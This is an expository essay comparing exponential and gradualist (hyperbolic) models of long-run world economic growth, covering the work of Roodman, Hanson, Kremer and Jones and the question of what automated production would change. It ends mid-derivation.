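# Exponential and Gradualist Models of Long-Run Economic Growth, and How Far They Extrapolate to Automated Production

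## What exponential and gradualist models say about growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* starts in 1 CE and also corrects for differences in living costs between countries. Other researchers have made rougher estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE and earlier. Two families of mathematical models describe how GWP has grown. In an exponential model, GWP grows by a constant percentage a year, either for all time or within each of a few long periods. In a gradualist model, this percentage rises smoothly as the economy gets larger, because more people can trade with one another and copy one another's ideas.

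The two families of models exist because the historical record contains two patterns that are hard to reconcile. The first is that growth has accelerated. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people living on $400 a year each) and output in 2019 at about $74 trillion. Output therefore doubled between fifteen and sixteen times in twelve thousand years, or once every 780 years on average, while the latest doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took nineteen years. Using the same data, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds that annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. *Historical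 economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, finds growth rates spread over five orders of magnitude in a series that the economist Bradford DeLong extended much further back.

The other pattern is steady growth. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind the essay, reports that income per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson gives about 2% a year since 1870 and finds only one real interruption, the Great Depression, though growth has been less steady in England and western Europe. Growth in world output is not speeding up at present either. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

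The two patterns concern different quantities, so both can be correct. The steady series covers output per head in one rich country over two centuries, while the accelerating series covers total world output over twelve millennia. Growth in total output is roughly population growth plus growth in output per head. Until about 1800, most people lived so close to subsistence that nearly all output growth came from population growth. World growth in 2100 will be much as it is now if output per head in leading economies keeps growing 2% a year, but higher if the longer pattern of acceleration resumes.

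### One equation for both families

The growth rate is the increase in output over a short period, divided by output and expressed per year. The doubling time is the time output takes to double if that rate holds, and it equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. Output therefore doubles every 23 years at a rate of 3% and every 2,300 years at 0.03%.

Roodman's papers use an equation that contains both families:

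growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a positive constant that scales the growth rate, and B is the scale effect, the exponent that links the growth rate to the size of the economy. If B is zero, Y^B is always 1, so the growth rate is s whatever the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the growth rate doubles if B = 1 and rises by 41% if B = 0.5.

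Solving the equation takes a few lines. The yearly increase in output is the growth rate times output, so

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting level Y₀ gives, for any B other than zero,

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t

When B is positive, the right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at a definite date. Y^(−B) is then zero, which means that Y is infinite. The date comes when t = Y₀^(−B) / (s × B). Since s × Y₀^B is simply the growth rate at the start, this simplifies to

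time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. AI Impacts reports that an economy growing at 1% a year on the historical trend would reach infinity after about 200 years, which agrees with the formula's result of 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200.

If B = 0, an economy that grows at 3% today doubles every 23 years forever. Its output becomes infinite after 67 years if B = 0.5, and after 33 years if B = 1. The table shows output in the three cases, starting from 1, with the growth rate at each moment in brackets.

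| Years from now | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 (3%) | 1.38 (3.5%) | 1.43 (4.3%) |
| 20 | 1.82 (3%) | 2.04 (4.3%) | 2.5 (7.5%) |
| 30 | 2.46 (3%) | 3.31 (5.5%) | 10 (30%) |
| 50 | 4.48 (3%) | 16 (12%) | past the singularity |
| 60 | 6.05 (3%) | 100 (30%) | past the singularity |
| 100 | 20.1 (3%) | past the singularity | past the singularity |

In the accelerating cases, the growth rate rises mostly near the end, because it is inversely proportional to the time left before output becomes infinite in the formula. Going from 3% to 30% a year therefore takes nine tenths of that time, whatever the value of B. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year explosive. With B = 0.5, the economy reaches that rate after 60 years, and the formula gives infinite output less than seven years later.

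No one expects output to become infinite. Roodman treats the singularity as a sign that the model has left the range in which it is accurate, and that some factor it could once neglect has begun to matter. One such factor is the time inventions take to spread. The equation assumes that they spread through the world economy instantly, but in reality this takes years, and with a delay of any fixed length output becomes very large but stays finite. Exponential models are also accurate only over a limited range, though a wider one, since at 3% a year output would multiply about ten trillion times in a thousand years. Robert Solow, who built the standard model of steady growth, distinguished between growth that eventually exceeds any bound and growth that does so by a fixed date.

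The literature usually calls growth with a positive B hyperbolic or superexponential, but authors differ on which values of B "hyperbolic" covers. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tests the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which is B = 1. Roodman objected in the comments on that paper that the important question is whether B exceeds zero, since any positive value leads to a singularity and evidence against B = 1 does not rule out smaller positive values. His own estimate for GWP is 0.55. Evidence against B = 1 is therefore not enough to show that growth was exponential. Below, "hyperbolic" means any positive B, and the text gives the value where an author has a particular one in mind.

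In economic terms, a positive B implies that people make one another more productive, and that the benefit grows with their number. Suppose the world splits into two equal halves that never exchange goods or ideas. If growth is exponential, each half still grows at 3%, and so does their total. Roodman concludes that a theory of exponential growth need not assume any interaction between the parts. With B = 1, each half would grow at only 1.5%, because it could no longer learn from or trade with the other. With B = 0.5, the rate would fall to 2.1%.

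### Growth modes and smooth acceleration

The simplest exponential model assumes one constant growth rate for all of history, and it fits the historical record badly. If output had always grown at 3% a year to reach its 2019 level, the world economy around the year 1150 would have been just large enough to feed one person. The long-run average rate of 0.09% a year is too low to explain a modern doubling of output in nineteen years. Hardly anyone defends a constant rate for the long run, though many forecasts for the coming century assume one for technology in the leading economies.

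A more serious version divides history into growth modes, periods in which one constant growth rate dominates. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses foraging, farming and industry as its modes. In the equation, B is zero throughout and s jumps at each change of mode. Growth then accelerates through a small number of transitions, and between them a larger economy does not grow faster. Garfinkel's preferred alternative to hyperbolic growth is similar, with a single step up in the growth rate during the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

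In the gradualist model, s stays fixed, B is positive, and the same process runs through all of history. The model treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as periods when growth was somewhat above an already rising trend. "Gradualist" here means without breaks, not slow. The B = 1 column in the table is fully gradualist, yet it reaches explosive growth in thirty years. Growth could also speed up sharply in the exponential family of models. If the growth rate has jumped before, it may jump again, and Hanson's extrapolation allows for a next mode in which output doubles in weeks. Someone who believes in growth modes will therefore forecast much slower growth than a gradualist if they expect no new mode, but may forecast faster growth if they expect one soon.

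### Fitting and extrapolating

Researchers fit a growth model by choosing constants that bring its curve close to past data. Extrapolating the model assumes that the same relation, with the same constants, holds for dates or sizes of economy that nobody has observed, and a close fit to past data supports that assumption less than it seems to.

The three curves in the table put output ten years ago at 74%, 76% and 77% of today's level, so the highest figure is 4% above the lowest. With data from that decade alone, ordinary measurement error would make the curves hard to tell apart. Yet 34 years from now, one has already gone to infinity and another has not even tripled. A longer history separates the curves better, which is the reason to use data from antiquity, but the oldest figures are also the least reliable.

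Even perfect historical data would only show how the growth rate behaves in economies of the sizes the world has already had. Suppose the true growth rate is s × Y^B × (1 − Y/K), where K is a ceiling set by some physical limit, and suppose that K is a hundred times today's output. The extra term lowers a growth rate of 3% to 2.97% today, and lowered it by even less at every earlier date. No historical series could reveal it. Output in this model never passes K, while output in the model without the ceiling goes to infinity, so their forecasts can differ by any amount even though the two models imply practically the same past.

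In the same comment thread, Roodman points out that if an analyst models output as a curve plus an error term but places no restrictions on the errors, every curve fits, including the profile of the Manhattan skyline. The fit can be tested once the analyst specifies how the errors should behave, for instance that they are independent of one another. A curve that levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps climbing will then fail the test, because all its errors after 1950 have the same sign. Roodman adds that hardly any of the literature on long-run growth specifies how the errors should behave.

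Two curves for modern productivity can lie close together and still give very different long-run forecasts. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares exponential growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, with growth that adds the same absolute amount each year. Additive growth is the case B = −1 of the equation, so its percentage rate falls as the level rises. The paper finds that the additive version fits the data better across countries and periods and gives more useful long-term forecasts. From a starting rate of 1% a year, the exponential version raises productivity by 65% in fifty years and the additive version by 50%. After a century the figures are 172% and 100%. If this is right, projecting a constant rate from even the steady growth of modern times would overstate future growth, which is the opposite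 of the error that gradualists suspect.

Without an agreed theory of growth, Davidson gives more weight to the recent steady growth when forecasting the near future, because those data are newer and better, and more weight to the long acceleration the further ahead the forecast goes. This seems a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't settle whether the conditions behind either trend will last.

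### What automated production would change

A regime is a period of history over which the relations a model relies on stay the same. An extrapolation holds only while its regime lasts, and the long acceleration of growth may already have continued past the end of one regime. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people. According to Davidson, this stopped being true in developed countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

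Economists call an input to production accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because a society can set aside part of its output to build them, but land is not. Labour was accumulable while population followed the food supply, but in rich countries it no longer is. A firm that doubles its profits can buy twice as many machines, but this does not double the country's workforce.

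Automated production means production in which machines can do all or nearly all the tasks that people do now. Davidson gives the example of a robot that can do any worker's job at lower cost. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and investment can increase it by building robots, without waiting for the population to grow. If automation is less complete, growth depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When this elasticity is below 1, the scarcest input limits output, even if the others are plentiful.

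Such a change would weaken the case for extrapolating the steady growth of the past two centuries, when labour was scarce and slow to increase, but it would not by itself show that growth accelerates. If output comes from capital alone, in proportion to K^α, where K is now the stock of machines, and a fixed share of output goes into new machines, then the stock grows at a rate proportional to K^(α−1). The exponent α − 1 corresponds to B. Diminishing returns eventually slow growth if α is slightly below 1, whereas output accelerates towards infinity if α is above 1. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* centres its objection on how much forecasts of an explosion depend on which case holds. Davidson expects full automation to make growth explosive, because machines would improve technology as well as add to the stock of capital.

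## Theory: why a growth rate would stay constant or rise

The equation growth rate = s × Y^B describes how growth changes with the size of an economy, but it does not explain why B would be zero or positive. Economists look for an explanation in the inputs to production, which are labour, capital, land and technology (the stock of ideas about how to use the others). B depends largely on which of these inputs grow because output grows and which grow for other reasons.

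### Solow's model

Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published the standard model of steady growth independently in 1956. In its usual form, output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is about one third, so 1% more capital raises output by about a third of a percent. Society invests a fixed share v of output in new capital, and a fixed share d of the existing capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate v × Y/K − d.

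Investment alone cannot sustain growth. If technology and the workforce don't grow, doubling the capital stock raises output and investment by only 26%, but it doubles the amount of capital that wears out each year. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops.

Now let technology grow at a constant rate g and the workforce at a constant rate n. Capital can grow at a constant rate only if Y/K stays the same, which means that capital and output grow at the same rate. Putting this into the production function gives

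growth of Y = α × growth of Y + (1−α) × (g + n)

and so output grows at g + n, and output per person at g. A society that raises its investment share from 20% to 30% ends up with output per person 22% higher, but its growth then falls back to g. The same process works after a setback. If a war destroys machines, Y/K is high, capital grows quickly, and the economy returns to its old path. This is a real strength of the model, since rich economies have often recovered in this way.

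The model does not explain g, however. Roodman says steady growth is "injected" into it, because it follows from the assumption that some input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Many long-range forecasts have the same structure. Davidson found that most of the papers he looked at that project world output to 2100 assume constant exponential progress in technology and take workforce size from sources such as United Nations projections. Their agreement on steady growth is therefore weak evidence for it.

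### Growth from a rising number of researchers

To explain g, economists began to model the production of ideas. Paul Romer (1990) started from the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the program just once. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than on ideas per person.

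In Romer's model and others of that period, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers would mean twice the growth rate, permanently. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradict this, and changed the equation. His version, which economists call semi-endogenous, is

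dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is less than 1, some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, zero if they make no difference, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

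Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = θ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If researchers are a fixed share of a population that grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth per person = λn / (1−φ)

provided that φ is below 1 and output per person is proportional to A. Suppose that λ = 1 and φ = −2, roughly what Jones infers from US research productivity. Holding growth steady while A doubles then takes eight times as many researchers. With population growth of 1% a year, income per person grows by 0.33% a year and doubles in about 210 years. With φ = 0.5 instead, it would grow by 2% a year. In both cases, long-run growth per person is zero if the population stops growing.

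US income per person has grown about six times faster than the 0.33% in the first case. In his 2021 review, Jones attributes the difference to changes that cannot continue forever. Of 2 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s, he attributes 0.5 to rising education, 0.2 to more people in work and 0.3 to a better allocation of workers and capital. He attributes another 0.7 to a rising share of people doing research and the remaining 0.3 to population growth. He calls these figures rough. Several rest on weak data, and the split between the last two depends on a value he assumes. If the figures are approximately right, steady growth since the 1950s came mostly from one-off gains that happened to follow one another, and growth should slow as they run out.

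Roodman doubts that population growth explains why economic growth has been steady. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world, and Jones warns against applying his model to single countries. But for the explanation to hold, the share of people doing research, or the number of researchers abroad, must have risen at about the right pace to offset the decline. Davidson still thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains recent steady growth.

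### The knife-edge problem

For growth to stay exponential with a constant population, φ must be exactly 1. With a constant number of researchers, the equation for ideas has the same form as growth rate = s × Y^B, with technology in place of output and B = φ − 1. Growth fades if φ is below 1 and leads to a singularity if φ is above 1. Jones (1998) adds in *Growth*, a short comparison of idea-based models, that when φ = 1, the growth rate rises with the number of researchers.

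Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, finds a condition of this kind in almost every endogenous growth model, meaning a model that itself explains why technology improves. In models where researchers invent new products or improve existing ones, the spillover from old research to new must have an elasticity of exactly 1. In models where growth comes from accumulating capital, the exponents on everything that people can accumulate, spillovers included, must add up to 1. Horii sees no evidence at the level of firms or industries for such exact values. He also cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that at least one exact condition always remains, even when the equations are made more general.

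How much this matters depends on how far φ is from 1 and on the length of the forecast. If technology initially grows at 2% a year and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate after a century is 1.8% for φ = 0.95 and 2.2% for φ = 1.05. Neither path could be distinguished from exponential growth in real data, and in the second case the singularity is a thousand years away. If φ = −2, however, growth falls to 0.3% within the century. A forecast for 2100 that assumes φ = 1 would therefore have little error if the true value were close to 1, but estimates of φ for the whole economy are not that close.

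Some economists have looked for a process that keeps growth steady without such luck. In one group of models, the number of products rises in proportion to population, so the number of researchers working on each stays the same. Jones points out that this requires two exact conditions instead of one, since the number of products must also rise in exact proportion to population. Pietro Peretto avoids the problem by letting φ exceed 1. When research becomes more profitable, new firms enter and spread research effort more thinly until growth is steady again. Davidson objects that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the concentration of many markets. A ban on new firms would also send output to infinity in Peretto's model. Davidson still takes the model as a sign that some such balancing pressure may exist.

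Horii's own solution starts from how statisticians measure growth. They compare the quantities produced in two neighbouring years at the same prices, then compound the yearly growth rates into a long series. Suppose products launched in the past year account for 2% of spending and output of all older products is unchanged. Measured growth is then about 2%, and it will be 2% again next year if older products become cheap enough for the newest ones to take the same share of spending. The measured series rises exponentially, although the number of products rises by the same amount each year and no single product improves exponentially. This requires only a steady flow of new products, falling prices for old ones and a limit on spending on very old ones, which are much looser conditions than φ = 1. The theory also implies that a constant growth rate in the official figures is weak evidence that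 technology itself is growing exponentially.

### Coalitions

The earliest argument for a rising growth rate concerned population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with creatures in a paradise that has unlimited food and no dangers. Each creature has a certain fertility and a certain mortality, and the difference between them is its "productivity", a. The population N then changes according to

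dN/dt = a × N

which is exponential growth and so requires no interaction between the creatures.

In a real environment the creatures do affect one another. Biologists usually assume that they compete, so that a falls as N rises and the population levels off. This fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, argued that it need not hold for creatures that can communicate. Such creatures can form coalitions. In the language of game theory, they stop playing against one another and become, in the limit, a single player whose opponent is nature. A larger coalition is more versatile and protects its members better, so a rises with N. The paper makes the increase a power of N:

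a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1+1/k), which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1/k. The fit to two thousand years of population estimates put k close to 1 and produced the forecast of an infinite population in November 2026.

The argument shows what kind of process could produce acceleration, but not that such a process took place. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed only that the assumption was "not absurd", and they chose the power function for convenience. They also did not explain what the members of a coalition do for one another. Kuznets partly answered this in the same year by pointing out that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use.

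### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into an economic model that takes only a few steps.

People produce output on a fixed amount of land. Output is A × P^(1−m), where P is population and m is land's share in production, about one third in a farming economy. Income per person is therefore A / P^m, which falls as more people work the same land.

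Population grows whenever income per person is above a certain level ȳ, and shrinks whenever it is below. ȳ need not be bare physical subsistence. If population adjusts quickly, income is always close to ȳ, and

P = (A/ȳ)^(1/m)

With m = 1/3, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the same income.

Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Since everyone can use every invention, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

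growth of A = g × P

where g now stands for research productivity per person. By the previous step, population grows 1/m times as fast as technology, so

growth of P = (g/m) × P

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Total output follows the same equation because income per person is constant. A population that starts out growing at 0.1% a year doubles in 500 years, then in another 250, then in another 125, and the formula gives an infinite population after a thousand years.

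The assumption about ideas is the special case λ = φ = 1 of Jones's equation. Kremer also works out the general case, in which everyone counts as a potential researcher and the growth rate of population is proportional to

P^(λ − m(1−φ))

The same equation for ideas thus produces steady growth if population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, and accelerating growth if population follows technology and the exponent here is positive. Kremer finds that λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 match both the modern and pre-modern periods, if technology grows at 2% a year in modern economies whose population grows at 1%, and if B was 1 before modern times.

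With less favourable values, the acceleration is weaker. If λ = 1 and φ = −2, as in the example above, the exponent is zero for m = 1/3, and even a population at subsistence would grow only exponentially. Kremer argues that land's share is effectively smaller once capital enters the model, and with m = 0.1 the exponent rises to 0.7. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore implies that this mechanism can explain less acceleration, and how much less depends on how much land limited production.

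One objection is that large countries do not innovate faster than small ones. Kremer replies that countries share ideas. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology that many more people had invented. He also considers that poor people may have less chance to invent. If so, a sudden rise in population could slow technological progress by making everyone poorer. With m = 1/3, this happens only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, the effect of income on invention does not change the result, because population rises only when technology can support more people, and income stays the same.

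Technology might also have accelerated independently of population, but φ would have to be about 4 to produce the same history. Kremer rejects this because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War. With φ at 4, that doubling would have made technology grow eight times as fast, and no such acceleration occurred.

### Acceleration without a singularity

Kremer built on a model that Ronald Lee published in 1988. In Lee's model, population and technology also drive each other and natural resources are fixed, but Lee follows the economist Ester Boserup in arguing that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer finds this hard to reconcile with history, because incomes and the pace of invention rose together, even though richer people should have felt less pressure to invent.

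The mathematical difference matters more for forecasting. Roodman explains that growth rates in Lee's equations depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Each doubling therefore adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in Kremer's simple model each doubling multiplies it by two. The table compares simplified versions of the two models with exponential growth. In all three, population starts out growing at 0.1% a year, and in the version of Lee's model each doubling adds 0.1 percentage points to that rate.

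| Doublings of population | Years needed, constant rate | Years needed, Lee's form | Years needed, Kremer's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 480 | 500 |
| 5 | 3,466 | 1,242 | 969 |
| 10 | 6,931 | 1,662 | 999 |
| 20 | 13,863 | 2,110 | just under 1,000 |

Growth in Lee's form keeps accelerating, but population is finite at every date. Over the first doubling, growth is even slightly faster than in Kremer's form. So people can make one another more productive, and growth can accelerate as a result, without leading to a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the exact form of the feedback, which the theory does little to determine. Kremer's form follows from the usual assumption that output is a product of powers of the inputs, but economists adopt that assumption largely for convenience.

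### Trade, practice and recombination

Besides having more inventors, a larger economy might be more productive per person because a larger market lets people specialise more narrowly, as Adam Smith observed. Kuznets thought that specialisation and closer contact also make researchers more productive, and cited the concentration of innovation in cities. This would put λ above 1 in the equation for ideas, though duplicated research lowers it.

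Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1962 that workers learn by doing, so that productivity rises with the total investment an economy has ever made. Suppose that technology is proportional to K^η, in a version of the production function where output is A × K^α × L^(1−α). Output is then proportional to K^(α+η) × L^(1−α). If α + η is below 1, capital and output can grow together at a constant rate only if the workforce grows, and growth per person is

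η × n / (1 − α − η)

With α = 1/3, η = 1/6 and population growth of 1%, this comes to 0.33% a year, the same as in the semi-endogenous example. If α + η is above 1, output accelerates towards a singularity even with a constant workforce.

Trade models give a similar result. According to Jones's 2021 review, several standard ones have increasing returns to scale, so income per person rises with the size of the workforce. If the population grows in these models, income per person grows at a rate equal to the strength of those returns times the population growth rate. Specialisation and learning can therefore make a larger economy richer without making it grow faster. Growth accelerates only if the gains also feed back strongly enough into the size of the economy, by supporting more people or building more capital.

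Recombination seems to offer a stronger feedback, but in Martin Weitzman's 1998 model it ends in steady growth. Weitzman suggested that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of ideas more than quadruples the number of possible pairs. But somebody has to test each combination, and the supply of possible ideas eventually outruns the resources for developing them. Long-run growth then depends on how much society invests in that work.

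Stuart Kauffman, Roger Koppl and others allow combinations of any size. They call the things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, analyse the equation behind this work. M elements can form 2^M − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten elements and more than a million for twenty. If a fixed fraction of these succeed in each period, M soon grows explosively. M reaches infinity at a finite date if the process is treated as continuous, but becomes enormous and stays finite if it is treated as a sequence of separate steps. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity comes from the continuous approximation, much as Roodman's comes from assuming that inventions spread instantly.

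The paper matches its equation to world population, world output, US patents and lists of milestones in cosmic and human history, but it makes a separate choice in each case about which combinations to count. For population it counts only pairs, on the ground that people reproduce in pairs. This is a weak reason for growth to rise with the square of population, since people do not have more children merely because there are more possible partners. Von Foerster and colleagues had already noted that in other species competition more than cancels the advantage of having more possible partners. The patent data are more informative. The number of US patents grew roughly exponentially, while the number of distinct technology codes in them rose linearly until about 1980. Counting combinations of the codes reproduces this pattern, so recombination may explain steady growth as well as it explains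 acceleration.

### When every input depends on output

Roodman studies the general case in which all inputs respond to output, and finds that steady, positive growth essentially never occurs. A simplified version of his model with two inputs shows why.

Let output be A × X^c, where X stands for everything other than technology that people can increase by producing more, such as capital, education and, in a poor society, people themselves. The exponent c measures how strongly output depends on X. Society spends fixed shares of output on X and on research, so X grows at a rate proportional to Y/X, and technology at a rate proportional to A^φ × Y/A. Three conditions must then hold for growth to be constant:

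growth of Y = growth of X

growth of Y = (1−φ) × growth of A

growth of Y = growth of A + c × growth of X

Substituting the first two into the third leaves only two possibilities. Either growth is zero, or

(1−c) × (1−φ) = 1

which would be a coincidence. If the left-hand side is below 1, the feedback is strong enough for growth to accelerate. If it is above 1, growth fades. Solow's model escapes the dilemma because it contains inputs that grow at a constant rate regardless of output, which gives the other inputs something to settle down to.

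In Roodman's illustration, capital, education and labour each have an exponent of 0.3, and fixed natural resources account for the remaining 0.1. This makes c = 0.9, so growth accelerates for any φ above −9. Roodman adapts existing estimates of research productivity to his equation and gets about −3, far above that threshold. Growth can accelerate even if ideas become much harder to find, as long as extra output also produces more people and machines to look for them.

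When inputs wear out, the instability can lead to decline as well as explosive growth. Roodman ran two simulations of an ancient economy that differed only in the starting level of every input except population, 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy hardly changed for a long time and then exploded around 1800. He had chosen its starting level to produce that date. The second never grew fast enough to offset wear and tear, and declined. If real economies worked like this, small accidents could have decided whether growth took off.

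The result implies that steady growth, rather than acceleration, needs a special cause. However, it concerns one family of equations, in which all inputs have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so plentiful machines and ideas can always make up for scarce land. With a lower elasticity, a fixed input could stop the acceleration. The result also applies only when every important input responds to output, and labour in the richest countries has not done so since the nineteenth century.

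### The fall in fertility

Kremer's simple model requires population to keep up with technology however fast technology improves, which is biologically impossible. In his fuller model, population growth depends on income and has a maximum. While technology improves slowly, population growth absorbs nearly all the gains. As technology improves faster, population must also grow faster to absorb them, which requires slightly higher income per person, so income starts to rise. Eventually technology improves too fast for even the maximum population growth to keep up, and income rises quickly.

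Kremer then assumes that above a certain income people have fewer children. He lists several reasons from earlier research, including that higher wages mean parents give up more income to spend time raising children, especially as women's pay rises, and that parents have more reason to invest in education. Oded Galor argues that technology itself raised the demand for education, which led parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Roodman cites United Nations figures in which worldwide fertility falls from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

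In this account, ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. This loop also makes people richer, and acceleration ends because richer people have smaller families. Fertility had been falling for decades when Kremer wrote, and he put the fall into his model because he had seen it in the data, so he did not predict it. But evidence from outside the growth record supports the assumption that richer people have smaller families, and it explains why acceleration would stop about when it did.

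In Roodman's illustrative example, c falls from 0.9 to 0.6 if labour no longer responds to output. With φ = −3, the product (1−c) × (1−φ) rises from 0.4 to 1.6, which takes the economy from accelerating growth to stable growth. Output then grows twice as fast as the workforce, so a workforce that grows by 1% a year gives 2% growth in output and 1% in output per person.

On this view, the steady growth of the past century is temporary, as was the acceleration before it. Even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth slows from 1% to 0.7% a year by 2100, and in the example growth in output per person would slow by the same amount. Davidson therefore expects growth to decline over the century if people remain the main source of ideas. In Galor and David Weil's model, slower technical progress raises fertility again, which could soften the decline. Without such a feedback,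 or another input that can take over population's former role, the semi-endogenous model implies that growth in output per person ends when the number of researchers stops rising.

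## Curve fits: history as a sequence of exponential periods

In theory, growth can stay steady or accelerate, depending on exponents that nobody has measured well, so some researchers have fitted curves directly to the historical record. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* is the main attempt to do this with exponential growth. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

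Hanson revised the paper several times. The numbers below come from the May 2000 version unless the text gives another date. A substantially newer version followed in October 2000, but the fitted growth rates seem to have changed little. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), an essay that refers readers to the newer version, Hanson gives doubling times of about 225,000, 900 and 6 years, compared with 224,000, 909 and 6.3 in the May version.

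### Two million years in 54 points

Hanson started from DeLong's series for world output, which goes back to 1 million BCE. Because nobody recorded output for most of that time, DeLong estimated it from population, using a straight-line relation between population growth and income per head that seems to hold when incomes are low. For dates before 10,000 BCE, DeLong relied on population estimates made in 1960, which Hanson considered speculative and replaced with two newer ones. One, based on genetic evidence, is about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE. The other is about half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, which Hanson dated to 750,000 BCE. The finished series has 54 points and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

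The fit for the foraging era therefore depends on three population estimates, the last of which is about four million people in 10,000 BCE. Growth looks steady mainly because of the date Hanson chose for the second estimate, half a million people. He put it at 750,000 BCE, which means population doubled every 220,000 years before that date and every 250,000 years after it. If the population reached half a million in 1 million BCE instead, the doubling time lengthened from 180,000 to 330,000 years. If it did so in 500,000 BCE, the doubling time shortened from 270,000 to 160,000 years. The estimates are compatible with slowing, steady or accelerating growth among foragers.

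### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's first model is a sum of exponential terms:

Y = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term has a starting size c and a doubling time D. The growth rate of the total is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. A fast-growing term that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a long time. But once it reaches a tenth of output, it reaches nine tenths after only 6.3 doublings relative to the rest, and by then the whole economy grows almost as fast as the new term.

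Hanson chose the constants that minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of output. A sum of four exponential terms had an average error of 1.8%. The terms had doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and became the largest in 2 million BCE, 4700 BCE, 1730 and 1903 respectively. A sum of three terms fitted visibly much worse. Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004.

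Three of the four terms correspond to foraging, farming and industry, but the 58-year term has no obvious meaning. The model needs this term because growth in a plain sum of exponentials shifts too quickly from one term's rate to the next. If a 15-year term had followed farming directly, growth would have risen from near its farming rate to near its industrial rate in just under a century. In Davidson's figures, the rise from 0.3% to 3% a year took about five centuries.

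### Sudden and gradual transitions

To let the data determine how fast each transition was, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's term, y is the new mode's term and a is the transition power. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. If a = 1, C is the ordinary sum of x and y. If a is very large, C nearly equals the larger term, and growth switches abruptly from one rate to the other. If a is positive but close to zero, the switch is extremely slow. To include a third mode, Hanson applied the formula again to the result of the first two and the third mode's term.

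Differentiating the logarithm of C shows how this works:

growth of C = w × growth of y + (1 − w) × growth of x

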